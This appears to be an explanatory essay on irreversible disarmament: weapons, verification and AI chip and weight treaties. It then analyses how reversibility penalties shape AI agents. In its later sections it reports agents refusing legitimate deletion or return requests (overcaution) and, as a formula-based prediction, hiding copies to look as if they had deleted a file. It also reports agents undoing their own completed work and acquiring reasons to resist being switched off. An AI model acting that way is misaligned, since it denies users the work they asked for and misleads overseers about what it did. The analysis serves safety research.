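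Ukraine inherited its warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia for dismantling and received reactor fuel and money. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders and not use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could not get its warheads back when Russia broke its promise, so the case is a strong argument against making an irreversible concession in return for a reversible one. It is weaker evidence that Ukraine should have kept the weapons, because Ukraine would have had to gain control of them and maintain them against both Russian and American opposition.

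The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" conversion of the chemicals into a form unsuitable for weapons. In July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. However, inspectors could confirm only the destruction of what states had declared. Syria declared its stockpile in 2013, and international investigators concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

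The smallpox stocks are the best-known case for not destroying everything. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and its member states have repeatedly postponed destroying the last two collections. Supporters of keeping them want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines, in case smallpox returns from a hostile laboratory or from forgotten samples. In 2014 staff found such samples, dating from the 1950s, in a government storeroom near Washington. Opponents fear that the virus could escape from one of the two laboratories. Both arguments are weaker now that Canadian scientists have built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA. Destroying the last vials would no longer prevent people from obtaining smallpox, and researchers who needed the virus could recreate it.

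### Giving up weapons in stages

Suppose two sides have 100 weapons each and agree to destroy them all. If they do it in one step and one side cheats, the cheat has 100 weapons and the other side has none. If they destroy ten at a time and check each other's work before continuing, a cheat ends up at most ten weapons ahead. Ukraine's transfer of warheads to Russia began this way. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads while Russia delivered reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

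The checks have to keep up with the exchanges. If it takes three exchanges to discover that a side has stopped destroying its weapons, that side can gain an advantage of 30 weapons.

The last exchange is still a problem, for two reasons. A side that cheats earlier loses the benefit of the remaining exchanges, but after the tenth none remain. If both sides expect cheating in the tenth exchange, the ninth becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning, repeated back to the first exchange, can undo the whole agreement. The last ten weapons also matter more than the first ten. Cheating at the start leaves a side with 100 weapons against 90, which changes little, but cheating at the end leaves it with ten against none.

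The sides could make the exchanges progressively smaller. Steps of 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1 also add up to 100, and leave only one weapon at stake in the last step, though even one nuclear weapon may be too many if nobody else has any. The risk is also bigger at the start, when a side that cheats could gain 19.

An outside guarantor can replace the future exchanges that the last step lacks, by promising to punish a cheat or defend the victim. Suppose cheating in the last step is worth 10 to the cheat, and the guarantor's punishment would cost it 40. If d is the chance that somebody detects the cheating and g is the chance that the guarantor then acts, cheating doesn't pay when

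40 × d × g > 10.

To deter rearming that inspectors would detect half the time, the guarantor must be more than 50% likely to act. Ukraine's assurances did badly on this measure because one of the three countries that gave them later attacked it, and the other two had not promised to fight. A guarantee is more believable when the guarantor has already done part of what enforcement requires, such as stationing troops in the country or holding a large deposit from each side.

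### Checking what a state destroys

Inspectors rarely have time to open everything. Suppose a state presents 1,000 containers for destruction and 10 hold fakes. If inspectors open n containers at random, the chance that they miss every fake is about

(1 − n/1000)¹⁰.

To bring this down to 5%, inspectors have to open about 260 containers. With 100 fakes they would need to open only about 30, but with a single fake they would need to open 950. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than at catching one hidden bomb. If inspectors recognise only 90% of the fakes they open, the 260 rises to about 290. The calculation also assumes that the state can't predict which containers inspectors will open, so they should choose after it has sealed them all.

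Recognising a fake warhead is difficult because a thorough examination would reveal how the real one works. That could help the inspectors' country defend against it, or help another country build one. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that compares a warhead with a genuine one and reveals almost nothing else. It works roughly as follows:

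1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that is very likely to be genuine, for instance by picking one at random from a deployed missile.
2. The owner secretly loads two identical sets of detectors with starting counts. These are the "negative" of the image that a genuine warhead would produce.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set to put behind the reference and which behind the warhead they are testing.
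4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, and each detector adds the neutrons that reach it to its starting count.

Suppose 600 neutrons reach a particular detector through a genuine warhead. The owner gives that detector a starting count of 400, for a total of 1,000. A detector that only 250 neutrons reach gets a starting count of 750. Apart from random variation, every detector then shows 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a dummy lets 700 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector shows 1,100.

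The owner could try to hide the dummy by giving one set a starting count of 300 at that point. But half the time the inspectors would put that set behind the reference, where it would show 900. After five tests with newly loaded detectors, the owner would have a 3% chance of going undetected. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the method in computer simulations, and a team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated it with real neutrons and blocks of metal. Inspectors still have to find a genuine reference, and the method can't detect a warhead that the owner never presents.

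### Why an absence is harder to verify

Inspectors can watch a weapon being destroyed, because this happens at a known place and time. To verify that no weapons remain, they would have to rule out every place where one might be. The same is true of verifying that no copies of a cryptographic key remain.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden stockpile, and that a national search would find one 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

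(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 3.2%.

A second search of the same places may hardly reduce the chance that weapons remain hidden, because it would tend to miss whatever the first one missed. Inspectors do better with a different kind of evidence, such as comparing a factory's production records with the material the state declares, or interviewing people who worked there.

A state that destroys its weapons without witnesses loses some of this evidence. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 and could not prove it later. Suspicion about the missing weapons helped lead to the American-led invasion of 2003, after which searchers found no stockpiles.

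Verifying that something is absent also has no natural end. The United States and the Soviet Union took three years to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty, and inspections continued for ten more. The inspections then stopped, partly to save money. Mayhew and colleagues argue that stopping them left room for the suspicions of cheating that ended the treaty in 2019.

### Should states keep the ability to rebuild?

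Some critics reject irreversibility as a goal. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that it makes no sense to demand irreversible disarmament because it is impossible, and doubts that it would be good in itself, since states don't acquire nuclear weapons by accident. A state that has destroyed its factories and dispersed its experts is also vulnerable if its partner cheats. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell suggested that the ability to rebuild could deter cheating by itself, because a state gains little from secretly building a bomb if its rival can have one a few weeks later.

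Treating irreversibility as a matter of degree answers the point about impossibility. The argument about deterrence is stronger, and a simple model helps to assess it. Suppose a cheat needs a months to rebuild, the honest side needs b months, and the honest side starts when it discovers the cheating after d months. The cheat is then the only side with the weapon for

d + b − a months.

| Cheat's rebuilding time | Honest side's rebuilding time | Months until discovery | Months with only the cheat armed | Months for others to stop the cheat |
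|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 31 | 5 |
| 36 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| 36 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Slow rebuilding is dangerous when only the honest side has committed to it. If both sides have made rebuilding equally slow, the cheat's advantage lasts no longer than before, and other countries have 35 months instead of five to apply sanctions or negotiate. Slow discovery of the cheating uses up some of that time, so deeper disarmament needs better inspection.

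Thomas Schelling gave another reason to worry about quick rebuilding in his 2009 essay *A world without nuclear weapons?* He imagined a dozen countries with plans to rebuild at a moment's notice, each afraid that another would start first. In a crisis, they could all race to rearm or attack each other's factories to prevent rearmament. The ability to rebuild within weeks may therefore deter deliberate cheating in calm times but make war more likely in a crisis. It seems best for rivals to dismantle their rebuilding capacity together and at the same pace, so that neither could ever rebuild much faster than the other.

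### Deleting model weights and disabling AI chips

Some researchers want similar agreements for AI. The obvious things to give up are the weights of dangerous models and the specialised chips that train and run them.

Like missiles, chips are expensive, made in only a few factories, and hard to hide in large numbers, which helps with disarmament. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about seven megawatts, not counting other equipment. A model's weights are easier to hide because they are just a file. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

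*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Members would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility.

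Under the draft, owners mostly keep their chips but may not scrap them on their own. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors have supervised and certified its destruction. Otherwise a state could report a chip as scrapped and move it to a secret data centre. A state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them.

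A state that was leaving in order to build a dangerous AI might well refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention three stronger measures that states could add:

- Each side could install killswitches in the other's clusters, able to shut them down permanently.
- All new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
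- States could put important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

A killswitch lets one side disable chips permanently, so a false alarm or a successful hacker could destroy a country's AI industry. Requiring regular approval for chips to keep running seems safer. If one country withholds approval, the chips stop until everyone agrees to restart them. This prevents either side from rearming alone but lets them correct a mistake together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that compute only when they receive a signature showing that approved software has checked the work, and estimates that this would take one to four years to develop. The locks would have to withstand an owner with physical access to the chip and a government's resources.

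If states keep their chips, they can cheat faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Even scrapping them would achieve less each year if research continued, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the draft's limit, so the draft also restricts some research. Delay makes the chips harder to find, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends that countries start tracking them soon.

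Verifying that weights have been deleted is much harder, and *The Closing Window* (2026) calls it an unsolved problem. Developers train a large model on many machines, each of which may hold a copy, and save many earlier versions. A developer that wanted to keep the weights could extract them from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. The paper concludes that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other countries would need at least to monitor what its developer runs, and that even this may not be enough.

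If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept this and try only to prevent large modifications, by limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. But people could still run those models on small clusters. The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-weight model, which needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

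Deleting weights is still worthwhile, since nobody can steal a deleted copy. But a state shouldn't scrap its chips in return for a rival's promise to delete a model. A better exchange would be for both sides to scrap chips, and to delete weights as an extra precaution.

Governments are far from doing any of this. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), their presidents agreed in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how this would work. These steps resemble the declarations and talks that Scher and colleagues expect to come first on the path to a treaty.

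### What an AI agent could do, and what people must decide

An agent could do much of the routine work of disarmament. It could compare inventories with production records, watch camera feeds for unexpected movements and work out how many containers to open. Each side should use its own agent, because neither has reason to trust the other's. To prevent either agent from steering the choice of containers, each could submit a sealed random number, and the two could combine the numbers after opening both.

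An agent could also carry out the destruction, for example by deleting the listed weights while inspectors watch. It would need approval for each item from an official with authority over it, and it must not keep a spare copy for its own side. It shouldn't delete or certify the deletion of the model it runs on, since nobody could be sure it had no stake in the result. If it finds a warhead or a cluster that its government has not declared, it should tell its principals and refuse to help them file a false declaration. People should decide what happens next, unless its principals have already authorised it to report such findings to the inspectors.

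The agent's principals have to decide whether to disarm at all, what to keep, when to go on to the next exchange, and how much undetected cheating to risk. The agent can calculate that raising the chance of finding at least one of ten fakes from 95% to 99% means opening about 370 containers instead of 260, but it can't say whether the extra safety is worth the cost and intrusion.

People must also decide whether an anomaly is a violation and how to respond, because a wrong accusation could end the agreement or start a war. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft treaty would allow military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. An agent that sees signs of such a facility should report the evidence and its own doubts, but it should have no power to order a strike or trigger a killswitch. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a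 complaint and five days to explain itself, so people should usually have time to judge the answer.

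## What reversibility penalties do when the task is irreversible

An agent that deletes model weights under a treaty or retires a key has to destroy every copy. Researchers have spent years designing rewards that discourage agents from permanently destroying things. An agent trained on such a reward may refuse these tasks or only appear to carry them out.

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer can easily reward a robot for crossing a room, but can't list everything it shouldn't break on the way. The designer therefore subtracts a general penalty:

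total reward = task reward − b × d(s, s′).

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, s′ is a baseline state, d measures what the agent has lost relative to that baseline, and b is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the world contains one file and one door. The agent starts with the file present and the door open, and earns a reward of 1 for deleting the file. It can open and shut the door as often as it likes, but it can't restore a deleted file. It can also slam the door so hard that it jams shut permanently.

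### Four ways to measure a loss

Let R(s, x) be the chance that an agent in state s can ever get to state x if it acts as well as possible. The simplest penalty, called unreachability, is

d = 1 − R(s, s′).

If the baseline is the starting state, deleting the file gives a penalty of 1, because the agent can never return to that state. The penalty is still 1 if the agent also jams the door. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) object in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

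They proposed relative reachability instead. For a world with n states,

d = (1/n) × the sum over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder each state has become to reach than it was from the baseline, with states that have become easier to reach counted as zero. Deleting the file puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Jamming the door as well leaves only one state reachable, which raises the penalty to 0.75.

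Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent n auxiliary goals, which can be random and have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect on goal i after taking action a in state s. A simple version of the penalty is

d = (1/n) × the sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

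If each of the four goals is to reach a different one of the four states, the penalty for deleting the file is again 0.5. Random goals can work because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once, and five random goals were enough in one of the paper's experiments. The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better at pursuing almost any goal.

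Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a bonus for remaining able to do whatever somebody asks next:

bonus = b × D × the sum over all future tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the chance that the next task is i, and the paper treats every state as an equally likely goal. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of g^N, where N is the number of steps to reach the goal and g is a discount factor slightly below 1. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − g before that. With g close to 1, an agent gets a bonus of b if it ends with the file intact and 0.5b if it deletes the file.

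| Measure | Loss from deleting the file | Loss from also jamming the door |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability of the starting state | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attainable utility, one goal per state | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Future-task bonus | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All four measures require some knowledge of what the agent can undo. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) estimate this from recordings of random behaviour. They train a function h that gives higher values to states that tend to come later, and subtract b × max(h(new state) − h(old state), 0) from the agent's reward. Broken vases come later than whole ones, so breaking a vase is penalised. But if the recordings showed an expert repairing pottery, whole vases would come later and breaking one might not be penalised. Recordings from a company whose technicians routinely restore lost files would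 make deletion look harmless.

### What the agent's effects are compared with

Designers mainly use three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

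When a penalty is measured against the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty measured this way took it off the belt. The same penalty would give an agent a reason to stop a shop's backups from expiring on schedule, which would preserve data that a customer had asked the shop to delete.

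The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can reward an agent for undoing its own work. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that such an agent might avoid its task or restore the default outcome afterwards. With stepwise inaction, the designer penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. The designer then has to simulate the future to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt.

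In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared several agent designs in five grid worlds. The agent should avoid one behavior in each world: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt that will destroy it, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
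| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, but penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

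None of these worlds required the agent to destroy anything, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the agent could carry out a deletion request.

### Refusal

If the designer applies the relative reachability penalty once, for the deletion, deleting the file is worth 1 − 0.5b. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent refuses to delete the file once b exceeds 2. If the designer applies the penalty on every step, using the inaction baseline, the total penalty over 20 steps is 10b, and the agent refuses once b exceeds 0.1.

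In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that simple reversibility criteria assume "the objective does not require irreversible actions". They give the example of making an omelette, which requires irreversibly breaking eggs. They suggest weighting the penalty so that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

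Such a weight can be hard to find. Suppose slamming the door saves the agent time worth 0.3. Jamming the door adds 0.25b to the penalty, so the agent spares it only if b is above 1.2, and it deletes the file only if b is below 2. The designs in the 2020 paper used weights from a list that included 1, 3 and 10. With a weight of 3, this agent would refuse to delete the file, and with a weight of 1, it would jam the door. If slamming the door saved time worth more than 0.5, no weight would work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn more generally that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

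Experiments have produced inactive agents. In their 2019 grid worlds, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Reaching the main goal ended the episode and reduced that ability to zero, so the penalty was 1 and the agent's reward was 1 − b, where b is the penalty's weight. When b was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that their agent stopped moving when they raised the weight far enough.

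### Hidden copies and undone work

A designer usually can't observe whether a file has been permanently deleted, and may give the reward as soon as it disappears from view. An agent that moves the file to a hidden backup then gets the full reward of 1 with no penalty, because it can still reach all four states. Real deletion scores only 1 − 0.5b, so hiding the file scores higher for any b above zero, and the gap grows as the penalty gets stronger.

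Ordinary tuning would not reveal the problem. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest penalty weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward. An agent that hides a copy earns the full reward at every weight, so a designer following this procedure would choose the largest weight on the list, 1,000.

The agents in these experiments had no chance to keep a secret copy, so this failure is a prediction from the formulas. They did undo their own work, however. In the 2018 vase world, an agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to be destroyed.

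Files can go the same way. Suppose deletion moves the file to a bin, from which the agent can restore it in one step, and the designer multiplies reachability by 0.9 for each step the agent needs. While the file is in the bin, the agent needs one more step to reach each of the two states in which the file is present, so the penalty per step is

b × (0.1 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.0475b.

When b is 1, leaving the file in the bin for 20 steps incurs a penalty of 0.95, which is almost as large as the reward. If the agent restores the file after one step, the penalty is 0.0475. The agent therefore deletes the file, collects its reward and then restores the file.

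Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to tidy up. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door does not reduce that penalty. An agent that enters a server room to wipe a disk should shut the door afterwards but leave the disk wiped. The inaction baseline encourages it to undo both changes, while stepwise inaction gives it no reason to undo either.

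Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task stays done. In the bin example, any reward above 0.0475b per step would stop the agent from restoring the file. Lindner and colleagues point out that a large enough reward could also lead the agent to ignore other damage, and that an agent that gains more reward with every step has a reason to resist being switched off. They add that some tasks have no clear point of completion.

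### Commitments nobody believes

A defender who destroys its only bridge gains from being unable to retreat, but a reversibility penalty counts the lost option only as a harm. If the penalty weight b is high enough, the agent won't destroy the bridge. With a lower b it might, but a challenger who knows about its training has reason to suspect that it kept another way to retreat.

In the earlier example, entering was worth 8p − 3 to the challenger, where p is the chance that the defender can still retreat. If the challenger believes that 60% of agents trained this way keep a spare bridge, entering is worth 8 × 0.6 − 3 = 1.8. The challenger therefore enters even if this particular agent has no spare, in which case the two sides fight. A developer that discloses such a penalty could thus make its agents' irrevocable promises harder to believe, unless outsiders can verify what the agents destroyed.

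### One unavoidable loss can make the rest free

If the agent does go ahead, a simple reversibility reward may not protect anything else. In the file-and-door world, deleting the file already raises the unreachability penalty to its maximum of 1. Jamming the door adds no further penalty, so the agent will slam the door and jam it to save even a moment.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that learned in small grid worlds. Besides the sushi restaurant, they used three designs:

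- In the vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent can walk around it.
- In the box world, which Leike and colleagues designed, the short path pushes a box into a corner and a slightly longer one pushes it sideways.
- In the coin worlds, the agent has to collect two or three coins, which disappear when it collects them. Boxes stand in the way, and the agent can save time by pushing them against walls, where it can't move them back.

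The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the sushi world, this means taking the customer's dish.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future task, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future task, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
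| Approximate future task, inaction baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward protected the vase because the agent could reach the goal without irreversible actions. In the coin worlds, it had no effect. Collecting the first coin made the starting state unreachable, so the agent lost its whole reversibility reward and pushed boxes against walls as readily as an agent without one. The same thing happened in the box world, where an agent that has pushed the box sideways can push it back, but then stands on the wrong side of it and can never restore the exact starting state.

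The 2018 experiments had a similar result. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible, unreachability scored 0 in the box world with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

The future-task bonus did better in the coin worlds because the agent could still lose the ability to complete other tasks. But its exact version ran out of memory with three coins, and the approximate version, which uses a small neural network, allowed about one unwanted effect per episode. The simulator also kept a perfectly reliable record of which coins the agent had collected, which a company rarely has for copies of a file.

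### Three possible repairs

A designer can reward irrecoverability itself, leave the authorised target out of the penalty, or choose a baseline that matches the request. The table shows what the agent earns in the file-and-door world when b is 1, assuming that slamming the door saves no time and that any test for hidden copies is perfect. Every row uses relative reachability except the last, which also counts states that have become easier to reach.

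| Design | Do nothing | Hide a copy | Delete for good | Delete for good and jam the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward and penalty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reward only irrecoverable deletion | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leave the file out of the penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Make both of these changes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Use "file gone" as the baseline | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Rewarding irrecoverability makes hiding a copy pointless, but the agent is then rewarded and penalized for the same thing, and it still refuses once b exceeds 2. Real tests also miss some hidden copies. If a test finds a hidden copy with probability q, hiding one is worth 1 − q and deleting the file is worth 1 − 0.5b. The agent deletes honestly only if q is above 0.5b, so with b at 1 the test has to find hidden copies more than half the time.

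This reward can also encourage overkill. Suppose it equals 1 minus the estimated chance of recovery, which is 5% after an ordinary deletion and 1% if the agent also jams the door to the room where technicians could examine the disk. Jamming the door adds 0.04 to the reward and 0.25b to the penalty, so the agent does it whenever b is below 0.16. In a real company, the agent might wipe a whole server or lock out the staff who run the backups. The designer therefore has to keep the penalty on everything except the target.

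Leaving the target out of the penalty achieves that. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, and a designer can give zero weight to the states in which the file is present. Deleting the file then incurs no penalty, while jamming the door still incurs a penalty of 0.25b. By itself, this change leaves the AI indifferent between real deletion and hiding a copy, since both score 1. If the designer also rewards irrecoverability, real deletion scores 1 and hiding a copy scores 1 − q, so any chance of discovery makes real deletion the better choice.

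Whoever defines the target can switch off the protection. An attacker who gets "the customer database" onto the list of exempt items removes the penalty that would have protected it. An honest employee could also expose files that should be kept by writing "old files" when only one folder should be deleted. Exempting an encryption key is harder because other data depends on it. If the exemption covers everything that becomes unreadable, it may include records the company needs, but if it covers only the key, the penalty for losing the records can make the agent refuse to delete the key.

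Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a map of what causes what, to identify the consequences of completing a task. The agent could then reverse its other effects but not those consequences. In the server room case, it would correctly shut the door and leave the disk wiped. In the case of a key, the rule would also forbid the agent to rescue a folder that the company lost by mistake. They also suggest that the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. That would help an agent that is unsure what an exemption covers, provided whoever answers has authority over everything affected.

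With "file gone" as the baseline, the agent compares the world with what the user asked for, so actually deleting the file incurs no penalty. Keeping a copy leaves two states reachable that shouldn't be, which incurs a penalty of 0.5, the same as refusing. This is the only design in the table that penalises a hidden copy without an outside test, because it uses the agent's own estimate of what it could restore. It fails if that estimate is wrong or if training teaches the agent to misjudge what it could restore.

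It could also lead the agent to act against people with good reasons to keep the file. If a court has ordered the company to preserve a copy, the file stays recoverable, so the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying that copy. A forged request would be worse, since the agent would lose reward for every file it spared. A designer should therefore set such a baseline only after confirming the request, and should include in it every copy that other people may lawfully keep.

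### From grid worlds to language-model agents

Attainable utility preservation has worked in larger worlds. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which the agent builds or removes patterns of living cells and should leave the green ones alone. The penalty needed only one auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration. In the most chaotic of the four tasks, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. Side effects fell least, by about a quarter, in the only task that rewarded the agent for removing cells. That is the kind of task that matters here, but one task can't show that the penalty works less well for removal in general.

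A company's computers are much harder to model than SafeLife. A system with just 30 files, each present or absent, already has more than a billion states, and computing relative reachability exactly means checking every pair of states. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an agent halfway through moving a database. The formulas cover only what the agent itself can restore, whereas exact restoration, as Waghmare and Sufi define it, also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

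Language-model agents can also read the request, which grid-world agents could not. A model that understands why a customer wants a file gone may delete it properly even if its training included a penalty for irreversible actions. But the arithmetic applies to any training score that subtracts points for lost options and rewards the appearance of success. Whether a model learns to exploit such a score depends on whether it ever tries hiding a copy during training.

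Developers can also put the preference for reversibility outside the model, in a program that checks each action before it happens. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built one in *POLAR*. For each tool, a person writes down how to undo its effects. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a partial remedy such as a refund minus a fee scores less, and an action that permanently uses up a resource or affects the outside world scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the score is below 0.80, or the program can't find a way to undo the action, it blocks the action and sends the customer a refusal.

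Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and domain. The table lists the models by their airline score without POLAR (on a scale from 0 to 1) and shows how much POLAR changed their average reward in each domain.

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change in airline | Change in telecom | Change in retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
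| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.060 | −0.209 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | +0.020 | −0.242 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | 0.000 | −0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | +0.038 | −0.100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.053 | +0.029 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.053 | −0.033 |

POLAR improved the reward in only eight of the 18 combinations. GPT-OSS-120B's retail reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. During its retail runs, POLAR blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 to exchange them. Many customers legitimately want to return things, and Kang and colleagues consider these refusals a plausible explanation for the losses. Nobody labelled the 1,745 actions blocked across all the runs, so they can't say how many would have been harmful.

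Even the gains in the airline domain may have little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed all the information POLAR needed to find an inverse in that domain, POLAR blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B, the model they used for this test, still gained 0.087 in reward, compared with 0.080 with the full system in a similar run. Blocking almost everything seems to have helped a weak model about as much as blocking selectively. All six models are well behind the best current ones, and the only two that POLAR made worse in the airline domain were the two that did best there without it.

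Another POLAR mode resembles a target exemption because it lets a blocked action through if the customer consents. But it detects consent by looking for words such as "yes", "sure" or "okay" in the customer's last three messages. A customer who wrote "okay, thanks" about something else could approve an irreversible action by accident. Kang and colleagues withheld the results for this mode because their records conflicted.

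A score based only on an agent's tools can't show whether a task requires an irreversible action either. *Revisable by Design* defines a "reversibility ratio" for each task, between 0 and 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts. An agent that can delete files only by moving them to a bin might get a high ratio, but it can't permanently erase a file when asked. Before the agent starts such a task, its developer should check that it has at least one tool whose effects can't be undone.

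Penalties for specific harms have a similar drawback. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for other teams, and some of these favours could damage the work of a team that wasn't present. A penalty for that damage reduced the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about what an agent's earlier changes had broken seemed to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them. Disabling a key before destroying it gives an agent the same kind of feedback.

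## Training an agent both to act and to hold back

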